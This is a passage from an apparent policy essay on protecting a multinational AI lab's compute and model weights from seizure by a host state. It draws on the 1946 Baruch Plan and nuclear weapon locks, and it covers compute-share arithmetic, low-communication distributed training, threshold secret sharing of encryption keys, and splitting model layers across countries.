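4. The seizure would be an immediate and unmistakable alarm.
5. The seizing state would then need "a year or more" to make enough weapons to influence a war, which gave the others time to prepare.

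The year of warning depended on further precautions. The consultants wanted to keep stocks of bomb material as small as possible and to "denature" it, contaminating it so that it would still work in a power station but not readily in a bomb. Wu (1972), in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US Congress, notes that nobody had demonstrated denaturing in practice 25 years later. So part of the warning time depended on a technical forecast that had not come true.

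The consultants also wanted to write the distribution of plants into the Authority's charter. Many countries would want a large production plant because it would also generate electricity, but host countries were to be chosen on security grounds. Each host could then choose the location within its borders. Members of a joint lab would have a similar argument about jobs and investment, which would be easier to settle before construction began.

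Reaching a balance would take years. In the meantime, the American plants would stay where they were, and *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* said the United States would be in a "favorable position" if the plan broke down, which was reassuring only for Americans. A joint lab that began with existing American data centers would go through the same unbalanced period, and because AI is developing so fast, those years could matter most.

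### How American officials and the Soviet Union responded

In a January 1946 memorandum, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff had already considered a pool of finished atomic weapons under the UN Security Council. They pointed out that the Council had no inviolate territory of its own, and they doubted that countries would agree to let one nation keep all the weapons. Dividing the pool among several nations would give each of them "ready-made surprise weapons". The consultants partly avoided this problem by dividing up plants instead of bombs, because a plant needs time to produce a weapon.

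On August 22, 1946, the American delegation to the UN atomic talks discussed strategic balance with a group of generals and admirals. The Department of State's *Notes of a Meeting* (1946) record no objection to the idea, but some disagreement about who should apply it. Ferdinand Eberstadt, a delegate, did not want the Authority to have unlimited power over where plants went, and suggested that it should need approval from the UN's Military Staff Committee, which represents the five permanent members of the Security Council. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, wanted the committee to have a say mainly over large plants. Admiral Turner expected little trouble, because the five powers were also the main industrial countries and therefore the logical hosts. Eberstadt replied that less developed countries would press hard for power plants of their own.

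At the same meeting, General Cabell proposed distributing the parts of atomic bombs among several powers so that no single nation could use them. The others objected that a great power could veto the assembly of a bomb and that the weapon would no longer be ready for immediate use. Both objections also apply to splitting the key to a model's weights among several states.

John Hancock, another member of the delegation, had doubts about the alarm. He had heard Oppenheimer explain the plan in April at the home of Bernard Baruch, the financier President Truman had chosen to present it to the UN. In *Memorandum of Conversation*, Hancock noted that Oppenheimer seemed to have great faith that Americans would act quickly if a country broke the agreement. He recalled that before the war everyone had known Germany and Japan were rearming, yet the other countries hadn't prepared.

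Baruch presented a revised plan in June 1946, and strategic balance remained part of the negotiations. According to Wu, the UN commission's September 1947 second report called for spreading plants and stockpiles so that a seizure would be unlikely to give an aggressor a military advantage. The commission wanted the treaty to set the principles for distributing them, because it considered these principles too important to world security to leave to the agency.

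The Soviet Union rejected the international ownership on which the scheme depended. Its delegate, Andrei Gromyko, called it "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable", according to Wu, and said it would let the agency interfere in the internal affairs of states. The newspaper report *Russia Wants Atomic Bombs All Destroyed* quoted him as adding in March 1947 that the agency would have a majority whose goodwill the Soviet Union could not count on. Distributing the plants fairly did not answer this objection, because even a plant on Soviet soil would have belonged to an agency in which the other members could outvote the Soviet Union.

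Probably no distribution would have satisfied Stalin. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* recounts that in August 1945 he had started a crash program to build a bomb. His foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, condemned Baruch's plan as a way to preserve the American monopoly. Gromyko wrote decades later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb.

The UN commission adopted its first report in December 1946 by ten votes, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet Union could still veto the plan in the Security Council. The US Department of Energy's *International Control* describes the plan as a dead letter by early 1947. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) finds that Truman had already lost interest by mid-1946, having decided that concessions would not change Soviet foreign policy. In 1947 Oppenheimer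 himself urged the American delegate to leave the talks. They ended in November 1949, soon after the first Soviet bomb test. The Authority was never created, so nobody has tested strategic balance among countries that distrust each other. Urenco's plants in three allied countries are the nearest thing to a working example.

### Do the premises hold for AI?

Guards would not prevent a seizure under this arrangement either. No force the members could post at a data center would stop the host's army, and the guards would need the host's permission to be there.

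Having similar facilities in other countries offers less protection against seizure for AI than it would have for the Authority's plants. The Authority would have owned every dangerous plant, so a balance among its plants would have been a balance overall. A joint lab would exist alongside many private data centers, most of them in the United States. If the members evenly divided only the lab's chips, they would ignore most of the chips an American government could use.

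Soldiers entering a data center would be an obvious sign of seizure. But the US government cut foreigners off from Anthropic's models with a letter on a Friday evening, and a host could secretly copy the weights without anyone noticing. The 1946 plan handled unclear cases well. Wu explains that a state that took possession of uranium ore would have broken the agreement whatever its intentions, so nobody would have had to prove a motive. A joint lab's members could similarly treat any order that keeps foreign staff out of a site for more than a day as a seizure, whatever reason the host gives. Because of Hancock's objection, they should also agree in advance how each of them will respond.

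The premise of a year's warning applies least well to AI. In 1946, Acheson's committee estimated that the first disclosures of American secrets would shorten a capable country's five-year bomb program by at most about a year, because the country would still have to build the factories and make the material. A host that takes a model's weights skips the equivalent of that work and could be running the model within hours.

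A trained model is therefore more like one of the Joint Chiefs' surprise weapons than a plant. An American official made the same distinction at the August 1946 meeting when he cautioned that the warning period would be very short as long as finished bombs existed.

The members can make up for the lost year in two ways. They can make sure that, before any seizure, every member has a copy of the weights and enough chips to run it. A seizure then gives the host no model that the others lack, so they need less warning. Or they can lock the weights so that a host that seizes the chips has to train its own model. The others then have warning for as long as the training takes, which depends on how many chips each side has.

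### The arithmetic of shares

Suppose the joint lab has 1,000,000 H100 equivalents, half of them in the United States, as in Forethought's draft. For capacity outside the project, Abecassis and colleagues give figures from October 2025: 1,079,000 H100 equivalents in the United States, 231,000 in China and 79,000 in the other six G7 countries together. If the United States seized the half on its territory, it would have 1,579,000 and those six partners would have 579,000, a ratio of 2.7 to 1.

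The split that would restore balance follows from a short formula. Let U be American capacity outside the project, P the partners' capacity outside it, J the size of the project and s the share of it in the United States. After a seizure the two sides are equal if

U + s × J = P + (1 − s) × J

which gives

s = 1/2 − (U − P) / (2 × J)

With these figures, U − P and J are both 1,000,000, so s is zero. The two sides would be equal only if the United States hosted none of the project.

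| Share of the project in the United States | United States after seizure | Six partners after seizure | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 1,579,000 | 579,000 | 2.7 to 1 |
| One quarter | 1,329,000 | 829,000 | 1.6 to 1 |
| One seventh (equal shares) | 1,222,000 | 936,000 | 1.3 to 1 |
| None | 1,079,000 | 1,079,000 | 1 to 1 |

Equal shares fail because they add the same amount of compute to members that start with very unequal amounts. If each member received one seventh, an average partner would have about 156,000 H100 equivalents after a general breakup, and the United States would have almost eight times as many.

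A bigger project is easier to balance because the existing gap is smaller relative to it. With 2,000,000 H100 equivalents, the United States could host 25% of the project without gaining a lead, and with 10,000,000 it could host 45%. Below 1,000,000, no split balances the two sides.

The formula assumes that each government could use every chip in its territory. But companies own most of these chips and need them to serve customers, and the government's power to take them over is contested. If each side could divert only half of the outside capacity in a crisis, the United States could host a quarter of the 1,000,000 without gaining a lead. However, the partners may also have trouble using their chips if the operator and supplier are American.

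These figures are already out of date. They come from a list of known clusters, and Colossus 2 alone now has more capacity than the whole United States had on that list. Epoch AI's newer estimate puts the United States at 72% of the world's AI computing capacity. Even if the partners controlled all of the 18% outside the United States and China, they would trail the United States by 54 percentage points. To close that gap, they would need a joint project larger than half of the world's current AI computing capacity, located entirely outside the United States.

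Full balance with the United States is therefore out of reach for any joint lab of a realistic size. The members could aim instead for a more modest goal, that no member hosts a larger share of the project than it pays for. If the United States pays for half the chips and hosts half, a seizure leaves each side with as many chips as it would have had by spending the same money at home. The partners lose time and the benefits of cooperation, but their money has not added to the host's lead. They would still be much better off than if they had built nothing, since the United States was ahead of them by almost 14 to 1 in the October 2025 figures.

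The shares also determine the warning time if the host has to train its own model. Suppose the lab trained its latest model in four months on all 1,000,000 H100 equivalents, and both sides start again from scratch after the seizure with all the compute they have. Under the half-and-half split, the United States would finish in about two and a half months and the partners in about seven. The partners would therefore have about two and a half months of warning, much less than the year in the 1946 plan, and then more than four months in which only the United States had the model. If the United States had hosted nothing, both would need a little under four months.

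Seizure by the United States is the largest risk in these numbers, but putting everything in one partner country would create another. If Canada hosted the entire 1,000,000, it could seize almost as much capacity as the United States has in the October 2025 figures, and about 15 times as much as the other five partners have together. The project would have to spread its non-US chips over several countries, with none holding most of them.

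Six partners with about 180,000 H100 equivalents each match the United States in computing capacity only if they can use their chips as one machine. Even then, they would fall short if two of them left the group during the crisis.

### Training one model at several distant sites

The usual way to train a model across several sites is to give each site a full copy. Each site processes a different batch of text and calculates how the weights should change to predict that text better. The sites exchange these proposed changes, called gradients, and all apply the average, so the copies stay identical. A long training run repeats this step hundreds of thousands or millions of times.

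A model with one trillion weights has one trillion gradients, and at two bytes each that makes 2 terabytes, or 16 terabits. A link that carries 1 terabit per second needs 16 seconds to send them. The largest Llama 3 model took roughly six seconds per training step, judging by Meta's published batch size and chip speeds. If a step takes ten seconds of computing and the chips wait for the exchange to finish, they are idle for 16 of every 26 seconds, or about 60% of the time.

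More bandwidth reduces idle time. At 10 terabits per second, the exchange takes 1.6 seconds and the chips are idle about 14% of the time. Engineers can reduce this further by sending the first gradients while the chips are still calculating the rest. A modern transatlantic cable can carry more than 200 terabits per second, so the members could plausibly buy a 10-terabit link. With more than two sites, the common methods of averaging gradients send up to twice as much data per site.

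Distance matters less for this kind of exchange. A signal takes about 30 milliseconds to cross the Atlantic by fiber, a tiny part of a ten-second step. Distance matters much more if engineers split the model itself between sites, because the parts must then exchange intermediate results many times in each step.

AI companies already train models across several data centers. Google did so for Gemini Ultra in 2023 and OpenAI for GPT-4.5, released in 2025. Microsoft has built a dedicated network between its large AI sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta, about 1,100 km apart. In each case one company controls all the sites and can build the links it needs. A joint lab would instead depend on cables through several jurisdictions, and a host that wanted to stop a training run could disconnect its site.

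Some of the lab's work, such as specialized fine-tuning, can run at a single site without these links. For the rest, Abecassis and colleagues expect concentrated compute to keep a marginal performance advantage, so they propose a few core facilities, fewer than there are member states. This makes sense as engineering, but it leaves some members with no site to fall back on after a seizure.

### Methods that synchronize rarely

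Another approach is to let the sites train separately for a while and compare results only now and then. The best-known method is DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication training, which Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023. It repeats the following cycle:

1. Every site starts with the same weights.
2. Each site trains its own copy on its own data for many steps, for example 500, without contacting the others.
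3. Each site calculates how far its weights have moved since the start of the cycle and sends this difference to the others.
4. The sites average the differences. They then move the shared weights in that direction, adding some momentum from earlier cycles so that the model keeps going where successive rounds agree.
5. Every site replaces its copy with the new shared weights and starts again.

In the example above, 500 steps of ten seconds take about 83 minutes. A 16-second exchange after that takes up only 0.3% of the time. Even over a link a hundred times slower, at 10 gigabits per second, the exchange would take 27 minutes and leave the chips idle about a quarter of the time.

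Streaming DiLoCo (Douillard and colleagues, January 2025) reduced this traffic further. It sends different parts of the model at different times, keeps the chips computing while the data travels, and shortens each number sent to four bits. For the one-trillion-weight model, the average traffic would be about 0.8 gigabits per second, a speed some home internet connections offer.

The separate copies may drift apart, making the combined model worse. In the first DiLoCo experiments, eight groups of chips communicated 500 times less than in ordinary training and produced equally good models, but those models had at most 400 million weights. In March 2025 Zachary Charles and colleagues at Google published tests on models with up to 10 billion weights. They measured the loss, a standard score of how badly a model predicts text. At 10 billion weights, two copies did about as well as ordinary training,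 and with four copies the loss was about 0.3% higher. The penalty grew with the number of copies but shrank as the models got bigger.

Loss falls very slowly as compute grows, so by the usual scaling trends, a loss 0.3% higher corresponds to wasting roughly 6% of the compute. For a project of 1,000,000 H100 equivalents, that would be like losing 60,000 chips. This waste still looks small compared with a year's delay or a successful seizure.

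Other groups have tried the method over real distances:

- In late 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, with 10 billion weights, on machines on three continents. The machines spent 83% of the time computing, compared with 96% when all of them were in the United States.
- In March 2026 the developers of Covenant-72B reported training a model with 72 billion weights on about 1.1 trillion tokens (word pieces) over the ordinary internet. It performed about as well as centrally trained models that had used similar amounts of compute.
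- In April 2026 Google DeepMind described Decoupled DiLoCo, in which a slow or broken site doesn't hold up the others. It trained a 12-billion-weight model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, with almost the same benchmark scores as ordinary training.

All of these runs used far less compute than frontier training runs. A common estimate of training compute is six operations per weight per token, which gives about 5 × 10²³ operations for Covenant-72B. That is about a thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, a leading model from 2025. The method could still work less well at a thousand times the scale, but results so far suggest otherwise, since infrequent synchronization has harmed larger models less.

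Dividing training would also be easier for a joint lab than for a volunteer network. The lab would have perhaps three to six very large sites with good links and identical chips, and the loss of efficiency is smallest when there are few copies of the model. The members could also choose how often to synchronize to suit their links. On present evidence, dividing the training among a few countries would probably waste less than 10% of the lab's compute, though the lab would also have to pay for duplicate staff and spare parts. Lost efficiency is therefore no longer a strong reason to put all the compute in one place.

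### A full copy at every site

Ordinary training across sites and DiLoCo both put a complete copy of the weights at every site, because each site has to run the whole model to work out how to improve it. A country that hosts 5% of the chips therefore holds all of the weights. Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model attempts tasks and learns from the results, is easy to spread over many countries, but the sites that generate the attempts also need a current copy of the weights.

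Some methods of shared training protect a site's data. Abecassis and colleagues cite a federated learning project between the French computing agency GENCI and the University of Bristol, in which each center keeps its own data and contributes only updates to a common model. This would let a member use its medical or government records without sending them abroad. But every participant receives the common model, which is what a joint lab most needs to protect.

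Keeping a copy of the model weights at each site helps maintain the balance among members. A host that seizes its site gets no model that the others lack, and the others can continue from the last synchronization. The danger is that each additional site makes secret copying and leaks to outsiders more likely. If each of six hosts had an independent 2% chance per year of secretly copying the weights, the chance that at least one did so would be about 11% a year.

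Each additional host country makes it harder for any one state to gain a lead in chips, but also gives another government the chance to copy the model. The members could keep the weights at three or four sites and use the rest for experiments on smaller models, but then some members would have chips and no model after a seizure. Encryption protects stored copies of the weights, but a training site has to use the weights around the clock.

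## Locking the model weights with keys held by several members

The members can encrypt the stored weights and divide the key among themselves, so a host that seizes the storage drives gets files it can't open. Governments have tried similar arrangements for American nuclear weapons based in allied countries.

### Two keys for one missile

Between 1958 and 1963, Britain hosted 60 American-made Thor missiles. The Royal Air Force operated them, but US law required the warheads to stay under American control. *The Other Other Missiles of October* (Twigge and Scott, 2000) explains that a British officer's key started the launch sequence and an American officer's key armed the warhead. According to Harrington Museum's *Thor in the United Kingdom*, the British crew also needed a coded message from the prime minister, and the American officer needed one from the president.

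Each government had a veto, but the British one was harder to get around. Only one American took part in a launch, so Twigge and Scott think the Americans could hardly have fired a missile against Britain's will. They consider it "perhaps not impossible" that a British crew could have armed one alone. In 1960 an RAF officer armed a missile by accident when he leaned on the American keyway. Engineers then fixed the fault on all the missiles. At a data center, the host country would have the same advantage as the RAF, because most of the people around the machines would be its own.

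The original plan was to keep the warheads in a central store, but getting the missiles ready would then have taken 57 hours, compared with 15 minutes if the warheads were already attached. British intelligence expected only 24 hours' warning of a Soviet attack, so in May 1960 the two governments decided to attach them. US Secretary of State Christian Herter was warned that the only real American control left would be one of the firing keys. A joint lab faces a similar choice, because its model is safest while locked but has to be unlocked to be used.

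### Locks against an ally

In late 1960 a subcommittee of the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy inspected NATO bases and recommended electronic locks for the nuclear weapons there. By one account, the inspectors saw a German or Turkish plane on a runway with live nuclear bombs and a foreign pilot in the cockpit, guarded by one 18-year-old American with a rifle. According to the National Security Archive, American officials wanted locks partly to prevent "an Ally Seizing a Weapon".

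President Kennedy ordered the locks, called permissive action links, in June 1962. The early ones made a weapon work only after someone entered a preset number. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) includes a report by Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, which lists four possible aims:

- to stop a single deranged person
- to meet the legal and political requirements of US control
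- to stop American or allied troops from using the weapons without permission in a crisis
- to make the weapons useless to an organized group or foreign power that seized them

Wiesner wrote that the locks of the day could not fully achieve the last aim, which would require a weapon to destroy itself if someone tried to bypass the lock. Later locks disabled the weapon after too many wrong codes or an attempted bypass.

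Encryption is a stronger lock than an early permissive action link, which protected a complete bomb that a skilled engineer with enough time might have rewired. Encrypted model weights are unreadable until someone applies the key, so there is no working model to reach by bypassing the lock.

These locks protected the United States from its hosts but gave the hosts no say, because the Americans kept all the codes. The members of a joint lab need a lock that no member can open alone, not even the member that pays the most.

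### Mixed crews at sea

NATO's planned Multilateral Force would have relied on multinational crews as well as locks. *An Analysis of the MLF* describes 25 ships, each with eight nuclear missiles and a mixed crew. In June 1962 the State Department's *Instructions for the Permanent Representative to the North Atlantic Council (Finletter)* suggested three nationalities per ship, with none predominant. They also called for basing the force at sea, partly to avoid the political problems of putting missiles on land.

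A mixed crew makes it hard for one country to take over a ship secretly, because crew members from the other countries would notice and could refuse to work. But having a mixed crew doesn't settle who may give the order to fire. Kustnetsov (2004), in *The Multilateral Force debates*, recounts that Kennedy's guidelines included a proposal for a committee that could fire only by unanimous vote. West Germany worried that other European members could then veto the use of the weapons on German territory.

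The US Navy tested a mixed crew on the destroyer *Claude V. Ricketts* from June 1964 to the end of 1965. According to The Big Nickel's *Mixed Manning Demonstration Was a Success*, no country was supposed to supply more than 40% of any department, though the captain and his deputy were both American. The crew cooperated well, but in December 1964 President Johnson stopped pressing the Europeans to join the proposed mixed-crew force, and NATO never created it. The trial therefore offers little evidence of how such a crew would behave if its governments fell out.

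Mixed shifts at a data center could make secret copying harder in the same way. They would protect less against open seizure, because the host could send the foreign staff home.

### Encrypting the weights and sharing the key

Encryption scrambles a file with a key, a long random number. A common modern key has 256 bits, or 32 bytes, which is too long to guess even with all the computers in the world. A model with one trillion weights takes up about 2 terabytes, and the members can protect all of it by protecting the 32-byte key.

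If one member kept the key, all the others would depend on that member, but if every member had a copy, the host would have one too. In 1979, the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a solution called secret sharing. *NOMAI* (2026) defines the secret as the value of a random polynomial at zero, and each holder receives the polynomial's value at a different point.

Suppose the secret is 7 and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. A computer picks a random number, in this case 3, and forms the line

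f(x) = 7 + 3x (modulo 11)

"Modulo 11" means that only the remainder after division by 11 counts, so 13 becomes 2. For a negative number, add 11 until the result is between 0 and 10. The three holders get these shares:

- Holder 1: 7 + 3 = 10
- Holder 2: 7 + 6 = 13, which becomes 2
- Holder 3: 7 + 9 = 16, which becomes 5

Two points determine a line, so any two holders can work out the slope and then follow the line back to x = 0:

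| Holders | Slope of the line | Secret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 2 − 10 = −8, which becomes 3 | 10 − 3 = 7 |
| 1 and 3 | 5 − 10 = −5, which becomes 6; over two steps, that is 3 per step | 10 − 3 = 7 |
| 2 and 3 | 5 − 2 = 3 | 2 − 6 = −4, which becomes 7 |

Without another share, Holder 1 knows only that the secret plus the slope equals 10, modulo 11. For example, the secret could be 0 with a slope of 10, or 1 with a slope of 9. Each of the eleven possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and the computer chose the slope at random, so all eleven are still equally likely. Even unlimited computing power would not help, because one share contains no information about the secret.

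For a threshold of k holders, the computer uses a polynomial of degree k − 1 instead of a line, so a six-of-nine key needs a polynomial of degree five. For a real key, the computer also replaces 11 with a prime of more than 256 bits.

### Sharing the weights themselves

The members could also split the weights instead of the key. *SecureRouter* (2026) uses a simple version with two parties. Each party gets a random-looking number for every weight, and the two numbers add up to the actual weight. Each share is as large as the whole model, so nine shares of a 2-terabyte model take up 18 terabytes. That much data is cheap to store but slow to collect, whereas shares of the key would arrive almost instantly.

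If the members split only the key, a host with the only copy of the encrypted file couldn't read it but could still keep it from everyone else. Each member should therefore store a complete encrypted copy in its own country, along with its share of the key. After a seizure, any k of them could recover the model without the host's help. They should also use a new key for each version of the model, so that one leaked key opens only one version.

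Splitting the key is simpler for storage, but splitting the weights is more useful if the members want to run the model without ever assembling it in one place.

### From the key ceremony to the last renewal

The members create the key in a ceremony, a witnessed procedure that lets everyone check that nobody keeps a copy. The best-known example protects the root key of the internet's domain name system, a key that helps computers check that web addresses are genuine. ICANN, which manages the key, has held regular ceremonies since 2010, with key holders from many countries. At least three of the seven officers assigned to a site must attend before staff can use the key. In February 2020 a jammed safe delayed a ceremony by several days. ICANN keeps the hardware at two sites, both in the United States, so the US government could seize it. A joint lab should put its key shares in different countries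 from the start.

In Shamir's basic scheme, the computer that creates the shares briefly holds the whole secret, and whoever built it might have arranged to keep a copy. Newer methods avoid this. In *HE-OFT* (2026), a system for jointly fine-tuning a model on encrypted data, each participant creates its own share of the secret key. The participants use their shares to produce a public key without ever assembling the secret key. Anyone can encrypt with the public key, but decrypting requires a large enough group of participants. With a similar method, a training site could lock each new version of the weights without asking anyone, but could not unlock it alone.

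Each member then keeps its share in a tamper-resistant module, a sealed device that uses the share internally and erases it if someone breaks in. The module should be kept in the member's capital or another place outside the host's reach. Aarne and Petrie (2025) warn in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that existing commercial security modules probably have important weaknesses for contests between states. Even an open design may contain a subtle back door. If all the members bought from one country, that country might secretly collect enough shares to unlock the model, much as the CIA read the messages of Crypto AG's customers. If each member builds its own module or buys from a supplier it trusts, a back door in one module exposes only one share.

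When the lab wants to use the model, it sends the members a request that names the version, the site, the number of chips, the purpose and the duration. Sastry and colleagues point out that the members need enough detail to judge a run, but some of that detail may be commercially sensitive. They suggest research into zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a claim about a run without revealing the information behind it.

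If enough members agree, their modules release the model to the site without anyone having to send the secret key there. *HE-OFT* includes an operation called a key switch, which turns data locked under the shared key into data that only one chosen recipient can open. At a joint lab, the recipient would be a sealed module in the data center, which would decrypt the weights and pass them to the chips.

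The permission should last only a short time, perhaps a day. Unless enough members renew it, the module in the data center erases its key and clears the weights from the chips. The host then gains nothing by cutting the cables, because the permission lapses if no message arrives.

Choosing the renewal period is a compromise. If the permission lasted a month, the host might have the model for an entire crisis before it expired. Daily renewal would shorten that time, but a damaged cable could then stop the lab by blocking a renewal. At a site as expensive as Colossus 2, each idle day would waste about $26 million if the site lasted five years.

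No mathematical method can make a key expire by itself. The time limit works only as long as the module follows its program, and the module is in the host country. Anyone who copies the weights while the permission is valid can keep using them after it lapses.

The members should also change their shares periodically, without changing the secret. In the example above, they could add a random line that is zero at x = 0, such as 4x. The shares would become 3, 10 and 6, and any two would still give 7. A thief who combined holder 1's old share with holder 2's new one would get 10 instead of 7. This protects against someone who steals shares slowly, one country at a time, if the members destroy their old shares. They can use the same method to exclude a member that leaves the project.

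### How many members should have to agree?

With a threshold of k out of n holders, any k can unlock the model. Any n − k + 1 can prevent this by refusing, and if that many lose their shares, nobody can open the stored model again. In the last column of the table, each member independently has a 10% chance of being unreachable or unwilling on a given day.

| Rule | Members needed to unlock | Refusals or lost shares that block it | Largest breakaway group the members can withstand | Chance that the lab can't unlock |
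|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2.8% |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 8% |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 41% |
| 3 of 9 | 3 | 7 | 2 | Under 0.001% |
| 5 of 9 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 0.1% |
| 6 of 9 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 0.8% |
| 8 of 9 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 23% |
| 9 of 9 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 61% |

The fourth column matters most in a seizure. Suppose the host and its allies among the members have h shares. They must have too few to unlock the model, while the others must have enough to recover it:

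h < k ≤ n − h

Requiring just over half of the keys to unlock the model lets the members withstand the largest breakaway group. If any three of nine keys were enough, the host would need only two partners to unlock it. Requiring all nine would prevent the host from ever unlocking it alone, but would also lock out the other members after a seizure.

Requiring every member's key is risky even when no member is hostile, because a government could lose its key, as even cryptography experts have done. In November 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research could not count the votes in its election because one of the three trustees had lost his key and the system required all three. It held the election again with a two-of-three rule.

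The table probably makes high thresholds look too safe, since members don't act independently. A powerful host might get five partners to approve by threatening their trade. Allies might also refuse together, which makes a blockage more likely than the last column shows. Sastry and colleagues warn that veto rights can give great power to each party that has one. A member could use its veto to demand concessions on something unrelated to AI.

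The members should give each country one share of the key, however much it invests. If they divided the shares by investment, a country that supplied 52% of the money could unlock the model alone under a majority rule. Forethought's draft avoids this by requiring two-thirds of the founding members to agree.

The members cannot enforce a higher threshold for releasing the model to the host's site than for recovering it elsewhere after a seizure if both use the same encrypted files. If five members can recover the model for themselves, they can also recover it for the host, so the lowest threshold determines how well the key protects the model.

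For a lab with nine members, requiring six of nine keys to unlock the model seems reasonable. The host would need five accomplices to unlock it, and if two members sided with the host, the other six could still recover it. But any four members could stop the work by withholding their keys.

### Proposals and current practice

Sastry and colleagues propose a similar system for approving large training runs. Several parties would share control of a "start switch", and the chips would run a job only if every party had cryptographically signed it. They call the idea speculative and say it may be justified only in extreme scenarios. Their main concern is dangerous training runs, but chips that enforced this rule would also prevent a host that had seized them from starting a new run on its own.

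*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that chips encrypt the model weights during training and that an oversight body decide whether to release the key. This would not prevent misuse by people inside the lab. If a joint lab relied on a single oversight body, the country hosting that body could also pressure it or seize the key.

Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival groups of countries could each supply a processor for the same device. If the processors gave different outputs, the device would lock. The sealed module in a joint lab's data center could work this way, so a back door built by the host's suppliers would not be enough to control it. Both groups would still have to trust the enclosure that protects the part comparing the outputs.

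AI companies already require more than one person to approve some access to weights. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it described security measures that included two-person approval for access to the weights and limits on how fast data could leave the systems that held them. The company did not expect these measures to stop the most sophisticated state attackers. Two-person approval also offers little protection against the host government if both approvers live in its territory, because that government can order both to approve access. A joint lab would therefore need approvers in different countries.

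A limit on outgoing data could slow secret copying over the network. At 10 megabits per second, a 2-terabyte model would take more than 18 days to leave the site. But if the site takes part in shared training, it may have to send about 0.8 gigabits per second to the other sites, even with the methods that send the least data. At that rate, a full copy could leave in less than six hours. A network limit also can't stop someone from walking out with storage drives, so the members would need to control what people carry out of the building too.

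### What the host can take from an unlocked model

Keys protect the weights only in storage and on the way to a site. The chips have to read the weights to run the model, so the decrypted weights normally sit in the chips' memory. According to *Sovereign by necessity?*, the Chinese company Moonshot recommends using at least 64 chips to run its Kimi K3 model. A large data center could run thousands of copies of such a model at once, and the host's engineers would need to extract the weights from only one.

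Training is even harder to protect, because the newest weights are always in use and the members can lock only saved copies. Keys are therefore most useful for backups, older versions and a finished model the members have not yet decided to release.

Keeping the model locked for most of the year protects it less than it seems to, because the host chooses when to seize it. If the members unlocked it for 60 days a year, a host that seized it on a random day would have only a 16% chance of finding it unlocked. But as a member, the host sees the requests to unlock the model, so it can vote for the next run, wait until the weights are in memory and then send in its engineers. Keys also don't prevent a host from secretly copying the weights during an approved run and continuing to sign every renewal.

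Keys work well against a host that moves too early or reveals its intentions. If the other members see soldiers gathering or receive an order that bars their staff, they can refuse to renew permission to use the weights. A host that hasn't yet copied the weights would then have to break into the data center's module before the current permission ran out. Chips that keep the weights encrypted in memory would make that harder, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cautions that existing AI chips may not withstand attacks by well-resourced states.

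## Running a model that no single country holds whole

Once a site loads the weights into its chips, threshold keys no longer protect them. The members could still protect them by placing different layers of the model in different countries, by computing on numbers that stay encrypted, or by sealing the weights inside chips that the operator can't read. Splitting the layers slows each reply. Computing on encrypted numbers usually takes at least a thousand times as long as ordinary computing. Sealed chips typically run only a few percent slower, but researchers with physical access have already defeated this kind of protection.

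### Splitting the layers across borders

A language model is a stack of layers, 126 of them in the largest Llama 3 model. Each layer takes in a list of numbers for every token, changes them and passes them on. Engineers already split large models between machines by layer. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) calls this pipeline parallelism. Successive groups of layers, called stages, run on different servers or racks, and small batches flow through them so that every stage stays busy. A joint lab could put each stage in a different country, so that no host has all the weights.

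Little data would cross the borders. In the largest Llama 3 model, the list for one token has 16,384 numbers, or about 33 kilobytes. The delay is a bigger problem. Suppose country A has the first third of the layers, B the middle third and C the last, and a signal takes 40 milliseconds between any two of them:

1. A runs its layers and sends the result to B (40 milliseconds).
2. B runs its layers and sends the result to C (40 milliseconds).
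3. C runs the last layers, chooses the next token and sends it to A (40 milliseconds).

A can't start on the next token until this one arrives, so each token takes at least 120 milliseconds and one stream of text can't exceed about 8 tokens a second. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) estimates 56 tokens a second for a model with 405 billion weights at a single site, so computing adds about 18 milliseconds per token. The total is about 138 milliseconds per token, or about 7 tokens a second.

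At that speed, the model still writes faster than most people read, so someone chatting with it would hardly mind. The slowdown matters more for long tasks, where a model that writes 100,000 tokens to work through a hard problem would need almost four hours instead of half an hour. Engineers could recover some of the lost speed by having a small model guess the next few tokens and the large model check them in a single pass. If each trip around the three countries confirmed three tokens instead of one, the speed would triple.

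The delay doesn't limit total output much, because the chips can work on other streams while the data travels. With 10,000 streams, the three sites would produce about 72,000 tokens a second and send about 19 gigabits a second across each border. But the sites would need almost eight times as many streams at once to keep the chips as busy as they would be at a single site, and each stream uses chip memory to store its text so far.

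Training could be split across countries the same way. One step of the largest Llama 3 run covered up to 16 million tokens, so each border crossing would carry about 4.2 terabits forward and as much back. With ten-second steps, that is about 0.4 terabits per second in each direction, which a dedicated cable could carry. No host would have a full copy of the weights, whereas the usual methods of training across distant sites give one to every host. But the stages depend on each other in every step, so any host could stop the whole run by cutting one cable.

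### Could a host rebuild the missing layers?

A host that seized its site would have only a third of the model's layers, which can't generate text without the rest. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024) sets the demanding standard that nobody should be able to extract a usable model from such a system with less computing than it would take to train one from scratch. Nobody seems to have tested whether a frontier model split among a few states would meet this standard, and the closest evidence gives reason for doubt.

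*Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (2026) examines an attacker who can run a locked model but not retrain it, and who trains a replacement to imitate it. Imitating a model with 0.6 billion weights took about a fifth of the computing that a standard rule recommends for training one of that size. Developers usually use far more computing than the rule recommends for such small models, so the replacement probably took an even smaller fraction of what real training would use.

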